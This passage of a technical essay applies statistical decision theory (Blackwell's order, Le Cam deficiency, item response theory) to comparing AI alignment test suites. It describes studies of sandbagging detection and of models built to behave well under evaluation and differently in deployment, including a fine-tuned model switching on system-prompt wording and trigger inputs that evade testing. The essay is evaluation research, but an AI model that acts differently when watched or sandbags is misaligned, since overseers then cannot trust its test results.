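In the other direction, someone with B's result should report every flag that B raises and also report a flag with probability y when B is clean:

0.60 − (0.35 + 0.65y) = (0.01 + 0.99y) − 0.10, so y = 0.207 and the error is 0.115.

A decision problem can confirm that no better garbling exists. A developer who thinks a model has a one in seven chance of being misaligned, and who assigns a loss of 1 to either mistake, has an expected loss of 0.143 with A and 0.101 with B. The gap is 0.041, so by the risk guarantee A's deficiency is at least 0.041. To bound B's deficiency, the developer again assigns equal losses to the two mistakes but starts from a 60% chance of misalignment. The expected loss is then 0.281 with A and 0.396 with B, so B's deficiency is at least 0.115.

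Repeating the calculation for the other pairs gives this table, in which suite C has rates of 0.40 and 0.10:

| What the developer uses | Shortfall relative to A | Relative to B | Relative to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.041 | 0 |
| B | 0.115 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.120 | 0.062 | 0 |
| No test | 0.250 | 0.170 | 0.150 |

Each zero off the diagonal marks a pair that Blackwell's order ranks. B dominates C but is only slightly better than C as a replacement for A.

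With two states, A's deficiency relative to B can also be seen on their ROC curves. It is the smallest amount by which B's curve must shift both right and down to lie entirely on or below A's. Torgersen similarly describes the Le Cam distance as a distance between the two curves along the diagonal.

These figures should cap the differences in expected loss found earlier for a developer with a 10% prior who loses 1 by withholding an aligned model, once each difference is divided by the largest loss in the problem. When deploying a misaligned model loses 2, A's expected loss is 0.031 higher than B's, or 0.016 after rescaling, which is below 0.041. When it loses 5, B's expected loss is 0.044 higher than A's, or 0.009 after rescaling, which is below 0.115.

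Dividing by the largest loss can make the guarantee too weak to be useful. At a loss of 10, B's deficiency allows it to cost up to 1.15 more than A's 0.49. But the developer could withhold every model without any test at a cost of only 0.90. The guarantee becomes much tighter if each state's error is multiplied by the largest loss in that state, as Torgersen's definition allows. The extra cost is then at most

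0.10 × 0.115 × 10 + 0.90 × 0.115 × 1 = 0.22,

so B costs no more than 0.71. Its actual cost is 0.66, because the developer has a better use for B's result than to imitate A.

### A lower bound from two states

There is a quick way to show that a deficiency is large without solving the program. Choose any two states, s and t, and let M be the best garbling, with error ε. By the triangle inequality, the distance between Q's distributions in the two states is at most the length of a path through the two imitations:

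TV(Qₛ, Qₜ) ≤ TV(Qₛ, (PM)ₛ) + TV((PM)ₛ, (PM)ₜ) + TV((PM)ₜ, Qₜ)

The first and last terms are at most ε. The middle term is at most TV(Pₛ, Pₜ), because garbling cannot move two distributions apart. Rearranging gives

δ(P, Q) ≥ ½ [TV(Qₛ, Qₜ) − TV(Pₛ, Pₜ)].

The deficiency is therefore at least half the amount by which the target separates the two states better than the source. For B as a replacement for A, the bound is half of 0.50 − 0.34, or 0.08, compared with the true value of 0.115. For a developer with no test, the bound is exact. For A as a replacement for B, the bound is negative and so uninformative, even though A does fall short. The bound is in effect the difference in expected loss when guessing between two equally likely states. Helgeland notes that a difference in Bayes risk under any prior gives a lower bound of this kind, so a better-chosen decision can give a higher bound.

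Suppose a suite's distributions of results for two models are only 0.02 apart, while another source of evidence separates the models by 0.90. The suite then falls short of that source by at least 0.44. If the two models are equally likely, someone guessing between them is wrong 49% of the time with the suite and 5% of the time with the other source. Rescoring the transcripts or using a better judge cannot close this gap, because both only reprocess the same observations, and the developer would need new ones. Ten independent runs could raise the suite's separation to at most 0.20, which would still leave a shortfall of at least 0.35. If the separation is exactly zero, repetition never helps, which matters when the target is the model's conduct in deployment.

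### The value of another run

A developer can also use deficiency to decide when further testing is no longer worth its cost. Helgeland compares n runs of an experiment with n + 1 runs. The extra run is not worth buying if it costs more than the deficiency of n runs relative to n + 1, multiplied by the largest possible loss. This holds for any decision whose losses stay within that maximum. For suite A, the deficiency of one run relative to two independent runs is 0.138, so a second run is worth at most 13.8% of the largest loss, whatever the developer's prior.

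Helgeland also proves a bound for when the unknown state is a failure rate anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a tester runs n independent pass-or-fail prompts, all with the same chance of failure. The tester can imitate one more prompt by picking one of the n results at random and counting it again, with an error of at most 1/(n + 1). After 100 prompts, one more of the same kind can therefore lower the expected loss by at most about 1% of the largest loss. The bound applies only to prompts of the same kind, since a new kind could separate states that the old prompts do not separate at all.

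Sometimes a developer can choose a suite after learning what decision it has to make. Wang proves that the most it can then lose, compared with having some other experiment, equals the smallest deficiency relative to that experiment of any lottery over its suites that reveals which suite it drew. When the other experiment is the three-level report that combines A and B, A alone falls short by 0.041 and B alone by 0.115. By Wang's formula, a developer who can choose between A and B falls short by only 0.030. This loss arises only in decisions with more than two options, because in a choice between deploying and withholding, the better of the two suites is as good as the report.

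### Rare states and unwanted decisions

A worst-case measure can depend heavily on states that almost never occur. For example, suite C, unlike suite A, can distinguish the evasive models from aligned ones. If the list of states leaves out the evasive models, A's deficiency relative to C is zero. Including them raises it to 0.15, even if only one misaligned model in a million is evasive.

One remedy is to average the errors, weighted by each state's probability, instead of taking the worst error. Van Rooyen defines deficiency this way, and *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (2018) does the same when the distribution over states is fixed. If 10% of models are misaligned and a tenth of those are evasive, A's weighted deficiency relative to C is 0.003. If half of the misaligned models are evasive, it is 0.015.

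Weighting can also reverse a comparison. In the two-state problem, B is the worse replacement in the worst case, with a deficiency of 0.115 against A's 0.041. With a 10% prior, A is worse, at 0.029 against 0.019, because B's largest disadvantage affects developers who think misalignment is more likely than not. The weighted figures are more relevant to a developer who is confident in the 10%, but a regulator with a different prior cannot rely on them. A small weighted deficiency also guarantees only a small average error, so the error can still be large on the rare models that worry the developer most.

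Torgersen's definition is a compromise that needs no prior. It allows a separate tolerance for each state, so a developer can require more accuracy where mistakes are most harmful. Suppose a developer replacing A with B wants a detection rate within 0.05 of A's. The developer can achieve this by withholding 31% of the models that B does not flag, but the false-alarm rate is then 31%, compared with 10% for A.

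The worst case may also come from a decision that nobody faces. Torgersen, citing Erich Lehmann, warns that problems of no interest can "afflict" the overall comparison of two experiments, and defines deficiency for a restricted collection of losses. One natural restriction is to limit the number of actions, as Blackwell considered in 1953 for exact comparisons. In the example with three faults, the first suite's shortfall of 1/300 disappears if only two actions are available. The same limit doesn't change the comparison of A and B, which involves only two states. *Comparison of quantum binary experiments* points out that two-action decisions already determine the full deficiency in that case.

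Another of Torgersen's restrictions applies when both the states and the actions have a natural order, as degrees of misalignment and levels of release do. If higher scores on the developer's suite always favor higher degrees of misalignment, it is enough to check the deficiency for each pair of degrees separately. This condition would fail if severely misaligned models were also better at hiding their misalignment, because a low score could then come from a model at either extreme.

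### The list of states

All of these versions require deciding which states to include. Adding a state can raise the worst-case deficiency but never lower it, so a developer can make a replacement evaluation look better by leaving out the states in which it performs badly.

The shortfall also depends on how finely the list of states divides the possibilities. Helgeland reports results by Torgersen on how far n runs fall short of learning the exact state. If the list is finite and every state gives a different distribution of results, the shortfall goes to zero as n grows, but if the state can be any number in a range, the shortfall typically stays at its maximum for every n. For example, enough prompts can tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%, but no number of prompts reveals the exact rate. Le Cam's *On the Information Contained in Additional Observations* (1974) found that for some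 very rich lists of states, the value of one more observation stays above some fixed positive amount, however many observations came before it.

This sensitivity is a reason to report the list of states along with any deficiency. It is less of a reason to reject the measure, because Blackwell's order also depends on the list, and deficiency at least shows how much the result changes when the list does.

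### When the program is too large

The linear program grows quickly with the number of outcomes. A suite of 20 pass-or-fail items has about a million possible patterns of results, so a garbling from one such suite to another has about a trillion entries. Full transcripts have far more possible outcomes. When there are only two states, comparing ROC curves avoids most of this computation, but with more states ROC curves are not enough in general.

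An approximate answer may be enough. Any garbling gives an upper bound on the deficiency, even if a better garbling exists. *Approximate Computation via Le Cam Simulability* (2025) proposes certificates that pair a garbling that is practical to run with a bound on its error in every state. For instance, imitating A by withholding every model that B flags and a random 20% of the rest gives an error of at most 0.12. Since the two-state lower bound is 0.08, B's deficiency must lie between 0.08 and 0.12, and finding this range doesn't require solving the program.

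For larger problems, researchers can search a restricted family of garblings and estimate the total variation distance using a substitute that is easier to compute. *Le Cam Distortion* (2025) takes this approach for machine learning and acknowledges that its guarantees hold only if the family contains the best garbling and the distance estimate is accurate. Accuracy is a serious concern for alignment suites because there may be few or no results from a rare kind of misaligned model.

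Research on real safety benchmarks has so far addressed a related but easier question, whether a short test can predict a long one's score. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted statistical models to the results of 192 language models on eight benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten items chosen to suit each model were enough to recover its full score, which cut the cost of evaluation by 97–99%. A small deficiency would require more, because the short test would have to reproduce the long test's results in every state. An item that only a rare kind of misaligned model fails has almost no effect on the accuracy of predicted scores across 192 models, so a method that selects items for that accuracy could drop it. If no other item separated that kind of model from an aligned one, the short test's deficiency would be at least half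 the separation the dropped item had provided.

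## Ranking evaluations by a single number

A developer who can afford only one of suites A and B has to choose between them, but Blackwell's order does not rank them, and deficiency gives two numbers, one for each direction. The practical view is that evaluators need a complete ranking and should accept a scale that provides one. In *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, Ginebra (2007) acknowledges that the information in an experiment has too many aspects for one number to capture. But ranking every experiment requires a number, so Ginebra advises choosing one that captures the aspect that matters most to the user.

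Ginebra's main condition is that an experiment must never score lower than one it dominates. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) treats this as the most fundamental requirement, because a measure that violates it is hard to interpret. Many scales meet the condition, and they can rank differently the pairs that Blackwell's order does not rank.

### Three scales

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which a suite's result reduces uncertainty about the state. If misalignment has probability p, the uncertainty in bits is the Shannon entropy

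H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At a prior of 10%, the entropy is 0.469 bits. Suite A flags 15% of models. A flag raises the probability of misalignment to 40%, where the entropy is 0.971, and a clean result lowers it to 4.7%, where the entropy is 0.274. The average entropy after the result is 0.15 × 0.971 + 0.85 × 0.274 = 0.378, so the suite provides 0.091 bits of information. Lindley (1956) proposed this scale in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* and applied it to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions.

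*Fisher information* applies when the state is a number θ that can vary continuously. It measures how sharply the probabilities of the results change as θ changes. For a suite that raises a flag with probability p(θ), it is

I(θ) = p′(θ)² / [p(θ)(1 − p(θ))],

where p′ is the slope of p. The higher it is, the more precisely many runs can estimate θ. To apply it to the three suites, suppose that θ runs from 0 for an aligned model to 1 for a fully misaligned one, and that each suite's flag probability rises in a straight line from its false-alarm rate to its detection rate.

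The *value of information* is the amount by which an evaluation suite lowers the developer's Bayes risk. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a given loss function and distribution over states.

| Scale | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information in bits, 10% prior | 0.091 | 0.094 | 0.038 |
| Mutual information in bits, 50% prior | 0.214 | 0.173 | 0.091 |
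| Fisher information at θ = 0 | 2.8 | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| Fisher information at θ = 1 | 1.04 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Value, 10% prior, a bad deployment costs twice a needless delay | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0 |
| Value, 10% prior, a bad deployment costs five times a needless delay | 0.210 | 0.166 | 0.110 |

Both other suites dominate C, so C comes last in every row. Blackwell's theorem guarantees this for the value of information and, because Shannon entropy is concave, also for mutual information.

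Garbling a result cannot increase Fisher information, which is the variance of the *score*, the rate at which the logarithm of a result's probability changes with θ. The score of a garbled result is an average of the scores of the original results that could have produced it, and averaging cannot increase variance. *Comparison of Experiments and Information Measures* (1979) sets out what dominance implies for Fisher information when the state has several parameters.

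Which of A and B ranks higher depends on the row. Requiring a scale to respect Blackwell's order does not determine which row to use, or even which version of a scale. For example, *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) proves that a family of generalizations of mutual information respects the order.

### When more bits are worth less

With a 10% prior, B has slightly higher mutual information, but A is better for a developer who loses five times as much from a bad deployment as from a needless delay. This developer should withhold any model whose probability of misalignment is above one in six. A flag from A raises that probability to 40% and one from B raises it to 80%, so either is enough to withhold the model. B's extra certainty doesn't change the decision, while A's higher detection rate prevents more bad deployments.

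Mutual information counts the extra certainty because, as Amin and colleagues show, it equals the value of information for one particular task. In that task, the decision-maker must announce a probability and is penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true state. Someone facing this task with a 10% prior should choose B, but even they should choose A if the prior is above about 13%.

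The gap can be much larger with three states. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, adapted here to model testing. A model has either a harmless quirk (probability 3/8), fault 1 (3/8) or fault 2 (1/4). The developer can apply either patch 1, which fixes only fault 1, or patch 2, which fixes only fault 2.

- The first test has two equally likely results. After one, the model has the quirk or fault 1 with equal probability. After the other, it has fault 2 with probability 1/2.
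- The second test also has two equally likely results. After one, the model has the quirk with probability 3/4 and otherwise fault 1. After the other, it has fault 1 or fault 2 with equal probability.

The second test provides 0.66 bits of information and the first only 0.31. But the developer can fix a fault half the time with the first test and only 3/8 of the time with the second, which is no better than always applying the first patch without testing. The second test mostly shows whether the model has the quirk, which doesn't affect the choice of patch.

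### Item response theory

Psychometricians, who study how to measure people's abilities and traits, have long ranked test questions on a single scale. Their main tool, *item response theory*, assumes that a hidden number θ, the *latent trait*, governs how a test-taker responds to each question, or *item*. In safety testing the test-takers are models, the items are prompts, and a safe response counts as a pass. The standard version describes each item with two more numbers. Its *difficulty* b is the trait level at which a model passes half the time. Its *discrimination* a is how steeply the chance of passing rises around that level:

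P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Researchers don't know a, b or θ at the start, so they give many items to many models and look for values that fit the resulting table of passes and failures.

The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), so the Fisher information of an item, or *item information*, is a²P(1 − P). Testers learn little about any model from an item that nearly every model passes. For example, two items might both have a difficulty of 0, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second has a discrimination of 1. For a model at θ = 0, the first provides 1 unit of information and the second 0.25. For a model at θ = 2, the first provides 0.07 and the second 0.10, because the model passes the first item 98% of the time. So even with a single trait, which item is more informative depends on the model the developer is testing.

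If a model's responses are independent given θ, the information from different items adds up, and the error in estimating θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. An *adaptive test* therefore updates its estimate of θ after each response and next asks the item with the most information at that estimate.

Under the theory, one score is enough if the formula is correct and testers know each item's discrimination. That score is the sum of the discriminations of the items a model passes. It is sufficient for θ, which means the pattern of passes and failures adds no further information about the trait.

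### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, applied this theory to eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 prompts. They collected one response per prompt from up to 192 models and scored it using the benchmark's prescribed method. They then fitted the formula separately to each benchmark to estimate one trait per benchmark for each model. For the 134 models with complete scores, they looked for *factors*, a smaller set of underlying variables that could explain the correlations among the eight trait estimates.

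One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The team used three:

- *Refusal strictness* links three tests of refusing harmful requests with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that do well on the first three tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard.
- *Truthfulness* links TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests. It is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness.
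- *Contextual harm* links AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, with a benchmark of health questions. Its correlation with refusal strictness is 0.65.

The statistical criteria disagreed about the third factor, but they firmly support at least two. A plain average of all eight benchmarks is therefore hard to interpret, because a model that refuses more of everything can raise some scores while lowering another. The team showed this cancellation using two harmful-request benchmarks and OR-Bench-Hard. A 25-item adaptive test recovered models' ranking on the plain average of the three with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the correlation to 0.96. However, the reversed average counts refusing a harmless request as a success, so it is a coherent measure of strictness but not of safety.

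Many items were redundant. Three fixed tests of 25 items each, under 2% of the suite, recovered models' rankings on the three factors with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. Random tests of the same length had correlations of 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection helped much more for truthfulness than for the other two factors. With 50 items, random selection recovered scores at least as accurately as adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks.

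In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found similar redundancy in six benchmarks and also used the trait to separate models with nearly perfect scores. On a set of 1,000 red-team prompts, 67 of 77 models were safe more than 95% of the time, but their trait estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A model that failed 43 prompts (a score of 0.957) and one that failed a single prompt (0.999) could be almost five units apart on this scale.

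Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested whether the theory can be used to detect *sandbagging*, in which a model changes its behavior because it is being evaluated. They told models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every item, some only for their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers then applied a *person-fit* statistic, which flags a model whose responses are improbable at its estimated trait level, such as one that fails easy items but passes hard ones. At a cutoff that also flagged 10% of ordinary models, the statistic caught 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of the triggered runs. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary strict one. Comparing the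 model's trait estimate with an earlier one caught 84% of these runs.

The experiment used only about ten runs for each combination of prompt wording and scope. The models were following instructions, and the team notes that models trained to evade detection might be harder to catch. The comparison with an earlier estimate would also fail if the model had already been sandbagging when that estimate was made.

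Person-fit works because it uses the pattern of responses that a single score discards. In the same study, a 40-item test could not separate 41 pairs of models on any of the eight benchmarks, yet the two models in a pair scored differently on a median of 1,052 items. Some of these differences are noise, since the same model's results changed between repeated runs on about 3% of items in one benchmark and 25% in another.

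### Whether a factor is the disposition that matters

Item response theory and factor analysis rely on differences among existing models. If no existing model has a certain disposition, or all have it equally, no factor can represent it. Before fitting, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 items that had no usable responses or on which every model scored the same. This is reasonable for measuring how current models differ, but it could remove the only item that a new kind of misaligned model would fail.

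The factors also depend on the choice of behaviors and models. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 37 behaviors, including deception, sabotage and acceptance of oversight. They found one general factor that explained 60% of the variance, and proposed that it might predict conduct on untested behaviors. But the factor explains only about 1% of the variance in self-preservation, which had a loading (its correlation with the factor) of −0.11. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that 24 models are few for this analysis and that the factor could come from developers applying similar training to many behaviors at once.

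General capability is another possible explanation. Petrova and Burden found that their factor had a correlation of 0.72 with an index of capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, had earlier found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with capability. Among chat models, for instance, the correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which measures how well answers match human preferences.

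Experiments that change one trait at a time give more direct evidence. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened 24 traits one by one in three models and measured the effect on the others. Three clusters of traits accounted for about half the variance. If a common factor caused these traits, strengthening one should have similar side effects whichever training method researchers used. But the side effects of training on example answers correlated only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning. With example answers, the effect of strengthening one trait on another also correlated only 0.18 with the reverse effect. Training models to be cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. A factor can therefore describe how models differ without being a cause of behavior inside each model.

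Psychometricians accept part of this objection. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their factor names summaries of statistical patterns, "not necessarily validated constructs", and say that serious safety claims need evidence that the scores predict something beyond the benchmarks. Testing the scores on models with known flaws would be one way to get such evidence.

Others have changed the method. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object that standard item response theory treats more of a trait as always better, which suits capabilities but not propensities. An agent can fail at a gamble by being too reckless or too timid. They give each task a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and make the chance of success proportional to

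1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(u − θ))).

The chance is highest midway between the limits and falls off on both sides. A language model sets the limits by applying a written rubric to each task, so the scale does not depend on which other models take the test. The team raised or lowered traits such as risk aversion in models from six families. The trait levels estimated from one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks, and combining propensities with capabilities improved the predictions further. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a general set of such scales so that results from different studies can be compared.

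This answers the complaint that a scale only reflects the current population of models. Success on held-out tasks is also better evidence than a high share of explained variance. But someone still has to think of a disposition before writing a rubric for it. The predictions also concerned traits that the researchers had deliberately induced, so they do not show that the method would find a disposition that a model hides.

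### When one number is enough

A single number is fully justified when the developer knows the decision, including its losses, and has settled on a prior, because the value of information is then the right scale by definition. The developer needs both the decision and the prior. *Comparison of Experiments and Information Measures* proposes fixing the prior and asking which experiment is at least as good for every decision. But Rauh and colleagues explain that this gives Blackwell's order again whenever every state has a positive prior probability, because changing the losses can have the same effect as changing the prior. For example, a developer with a 10% prior on misalignment who loses 9 from a bad deployment and 1 from a needless delay should act exactly like one with a 50% prior who loses the same amount from either mistake.

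A shared measure of uncertainty also can't rank every pair of evaluations without a prior. Feldman's *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments* shows that if one experiment ranks above another only when it leaves less expected uncertainty at every prior, the result is a partial order, so some pairs stay unranked. Suites A and B are such a pair, because their ranking by mutual information changes when the prior passes 13%.

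A single number can rank test suites for a regulator and several developers, even if they never agree on losses or a prior, provided that the state is a single quantity θ and the tests have a suitable form. For example, suppose each suite returns a score equal to θ plus normally distributed noise of known variance. The less noisy suite dominates the other, because adding independent noise to its score can produce a score with the same distribution as the other's. Ginebra cites a more general theorem by Hansen and Torgersen, under which Fisher information completely determines Blackwell's order for such experiments.

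Pass-or-fail items do not have this form, so a single trait does not guarantee a complete ranking for them. Fisher information still ranks one item or suite above another if the first has more of it at every trait level the developer considers possible. This also requires every model to lie on the same scale. Evasive models do not, because suite A's results would place them at θ = 0 and suite C's at θ = 1.

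## The case that no finite behavioral record is sufficient

A ranking can show that one suite is better than another, but even the best suite may reveal too little about how a model behaves outside the tests. Some researchers argue that this is true of every suite, because any finite record of behavior fits models that go on to act very differently. Whether they are right depends on which of three claims a developer wants the record to support:

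- *Identification*: the record singles out one latent disposition, so the developer knows how the model would act in every situation.
- *Decision*: the record settles which action is best, such as deploying or withholding the model.
- *Prediction*: the record lets the developer estimate off-distribution conduct, such as the rate of harmful answers in real use, to within a stated error.

Identification is the most demanding of the three, since someone who knows the whole disposition can also make the decision and the prediction. A developer can sometimes make the right decision without an accurate prediction, or have an accurate prediction and still be unable to decide. Suppose it will deploy a model only if fewer than one answer in 1,000 is harmful. If the model answers 5% of everyday requests harmfully, and such requests make up most of its use, the developer should withhold it even without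 knowing the exact rate. But if the true rate is close to one in 1,000, even a very accurate estimate may not show whether it is below the limit.

### Moore's theorem on unknown machines

*Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, published in 1956 by the mathematician Edward Moore, studies what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to its next state, and each state produces an output. The experimenter chooses the inputs, sees only the outputs, and may run several copies of the machine from the same starting state. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given exactly the same results, although a further experiment could tell the two apart.

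One way to prove this is to add a counter. Suppose the longest run in the experiment had k inputs. A second machine could copy the first but also count its inputs, and give a different output once the count passes k. No run in the experiment was long enough to show the difference. The second machine needs roughly k times as many states as the first, so an experimenter could rule it out if they knew the machine being tested was too small to hold the counter. Moore's theorem applies when the experimenter knows no such limit.

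A language model with fixed weights and no stored memory starts every conversation in the same state, so each conversation is like a run on a fresh copy of the machine. The counterpart of Moore's second machine is a model that behaves well in conversations no longer than those in the tests and badly in longer ones. The trigger could equally be a phrase or a date that no test contained.

Testers cannot in practice try every possible input to a language model, although the number is finite because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens.

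### A theorem about alignment tests

Santos-Grueiro proved a similar result for alignment tests. It makes three assumptions:

- *Finite testing*: testers observe behavior only on a finite set of histories of interaction.
- *Conditional behavior*: the possible models include some whose actions depend on a signal that correlates with testing, such as the style of the prompts.
- *A divergent pair*: at least two possible models act identically on all the tested histories and differently on some others.

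No test confined to those histories can tell the two divergent models apart, so a record from such a test cannot identify either one.

To prove this, let oᵢ be the tester's message at step i, aᵢ the model's action, hᵢ₋₁ the history before that step and z the signal. For a model with disposition θ, the probability of a whole history h is

P_θ(h) = Σ_z P(z) Πᵢ P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, oᵢ, z),

where π_θ is the model's probability of choosing each action. The factors P(z) and P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) depend on the test and not on the model. The remaining factor is the same for both members of the divergent pair, whatever signal the test gives. Every history therefore has the same probability under both models, and so does every score that testers compute from the histories. The total variation distance between the two models' results is zero.

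Assuming a divergent pair already gives most of this conclusion. The proof adds only that two models that agree action by action also agree on every possible record and score, even when the tester bases each message on the model's earlier answers. The proof does not need to assume conditional behavior, because two models that ignore the signal can also agree on the tested histories and differ elsewhere.

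Santos-Grueiro does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility result. The argument for the divergent pair is that a finite test leaves open how a model behaves outside the test, unless something else constrains that behavior. If every finite machine is a possible model, Moore's counter provides such a pair. A developer who has good reason to exclude machines of that kind can reject the assumption, and the theorem then does not apply. The dispute is therefore more about which models are possible, or at least likely, than about tests.

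Santos-Grueiro constructs two examples of divergent behavior. One is a simulation in which an agent must cross a grid containing lava. Every test layout had a bridge with visible guardrails, but only half the layouts in deployment had guardrails. One agent always avoided the lava, and another took a risky shortcut when it saw few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed nine times and the other failed eight times. In deployment, the careful agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the other in 48%.

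The other example is a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned it to print a "refuse" label when its system prompt marked an evaluation and a "comply" label when the system prompt marked deployment. On new requests it printed the intended label every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts without changing their meaning, the model printed a valid label in only 960 of 2,880 cases, and all but one of those were "refuse".

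The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can deliberately produce a divergent model, but not how often training does so by accident. The switch was also fragile, since it depended on the exact wording in the training data, and any tester who tried the original deployment prompt would have found it immediately.

### When the evidence settles the decision

Identification may not matter if all the models that fit a record call for the same action. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, made this into a formal criterion. Let E(s) be the benchmark's evidence about a candidate s, and let D(s) be the right action for that candidate. The benchmark is *complete* for the decision if some rule φ gives the right action from the evidence alone:

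D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every candidate s.

Such a rule exists exactly when all candidates with the same evidence need the same action. Any rule must treat candidates with the same evidence alike, so it would be wrong for at least one of them if they needed different actions. If they all need the same action, the rule can assign that action.

Rescoring the same evidence cannot repair an incomplete benchmark. The developer needs either new evidence or a reason to exclude some candidates.

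By this criterion, a clean record that fits both an aligned and a misaligned model does not support deployment. Mansouri and Arai also give a version that tolerates some loss. An action is acceptable if, for every candidate that fits the evidence, its loss exceeds that of the best action for that candidate by no more than a fixed tolerance. Suppose a developer loses 10 by deploying a misaligned model and 1 by withholding an aligned one. With a tolerance of 1, the clean record supports withholding the model. It supports deployment only if the tolerance is at least 10.

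This standard is much stricter than minimizing expected loss. It gives the same answer no matter how improbable the misaligned model is, whereas a developer who minimizes expected loss should deploy once the probability of misalignment falls below 9.1%. The strict standard suits someone who needs a guarantee. For everyone else, Mansouri and Arai offer a version that averages the loss over candidates, which amounts to the Bayes risk.

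They tested the criterion on simulated candidates for which the decision depended on a quantity that the benchmark measured only in part. For candidate c, the error in estimating this quantity is at most

δ_c + R_c g,

where δ_c is the error in what the benchmark does measure, g is the size of the part it leaves out, and R_c is how far the candidate can vary in that part. They certified a decision when the whole range of possible values lay on one side of the threshold.

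Even with no benchmark error, they could certify every candidate only when the benchmark left nothing out. They could certify 69.9% of candidates when g was 0.5, and 45.4% when it was 1, the largest value they tested. Measuring the same properties more precisely could not have raised these figures. But the result also shows that incomplete evidence can settle many decisions, because some candidates are so far from the threshold that the unmeasured part cannot change the decision.

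The gap can also mislead anyone who ranks by benchmark score. In another simulation, Mansouri and Arai compared five models that predict the quantity of interest. The model with the lowest benchmark error could certify only 6% of its top 100 candidates. Another model had a higher error but could certify all 100, because it covered the property the decision depended on.

Their audits of real data cover toxicology, materials science and handwritten digit recognition, not AI alignment. In the toxicology dataset Tox21, they asked whether the results of seven laboratory tests determine the result of an eighth. In 97.9% of cases, compounds with identical results on the seven tests did not all have the same result on the eighth. Yet always guessing the more common result was wrong for only 1.19% of compounds, mostly because one result is rare. By another of their measures, using the seven tests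 removed only about 15% of the errors made by guessing the same result for every compound. So evidence can fail the strict criterion in almost every case and still lead to few mistakes, though the evidence may contribute little to that accuracy.

Sending the unsettled compounds for the eighth test cut the error rate to 0.027%. Although chemists can often measure the missing property this way, a developer cannot observe a model's behavior in deployment before deploying it. A limited release comes closest, but its users and tasks may differ from later ones.

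### How far off a prediction can be

A developer who can't identify the disposition might still try to predict how much harm the model will cause. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derived a lower bound on the error of such predictions. A safe model and an unsafe one behave identically except on *trigger* inputs, which make up a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of deployment inputs, where δ > ε. Losses lie between 0 and 1, and the unsafe model's average loss is higher by L on triggers than on other inputs.

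The triggers can be unrelated to deception. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose makers tested it mostly in good weather and sold it to someone who lives where it always snows.

A *passive* tester draws m test inputs at random. The limit on this tester's accuracy follows in three steps:

1. If both models receive the same test inputs, their records can differ only if at least one input is a trigger. The chance that none is a trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ. The total variation distance between the two sets of results is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ.
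2. The two models' average losses in deployment differ by at least δL. Any estimate lies on one side or the other of the midpoint between them, and an estimate on the wrong side is off by at least δL/2.
3. If the two models are equally likely, the tester ends up on the wrong side with probability at least half of one minus the total variation distance, which is at least ½(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Multiplying the last two quantities gives Srivastava's bound:

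expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The error for at least one of the two models must be at least as large as this average.

A slightly different argument doubles the bound. Given any record, the best estimate has an expected error of at least δL times the probability of the less likely model. Averaged over records, that probability is at least ½(1 − ε)ᵐ, so the expected error is at least (δL/2)(1 − ε)ᵐ. With no tests and losses that differ by exactly δL, the smallest possible worst-case error is δL/2, which the tester achieves by naming the midpoint.

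Suppose that one test input in a million is a trigger, every deployment input is a trigger, and L is 1. After 100,000 tests, (1 − ε)ᵐ is still 0.905. The tester's estimate of average harm, which can range from 0 to 1, must have an expected error of at least 0.45 for one of the two models.

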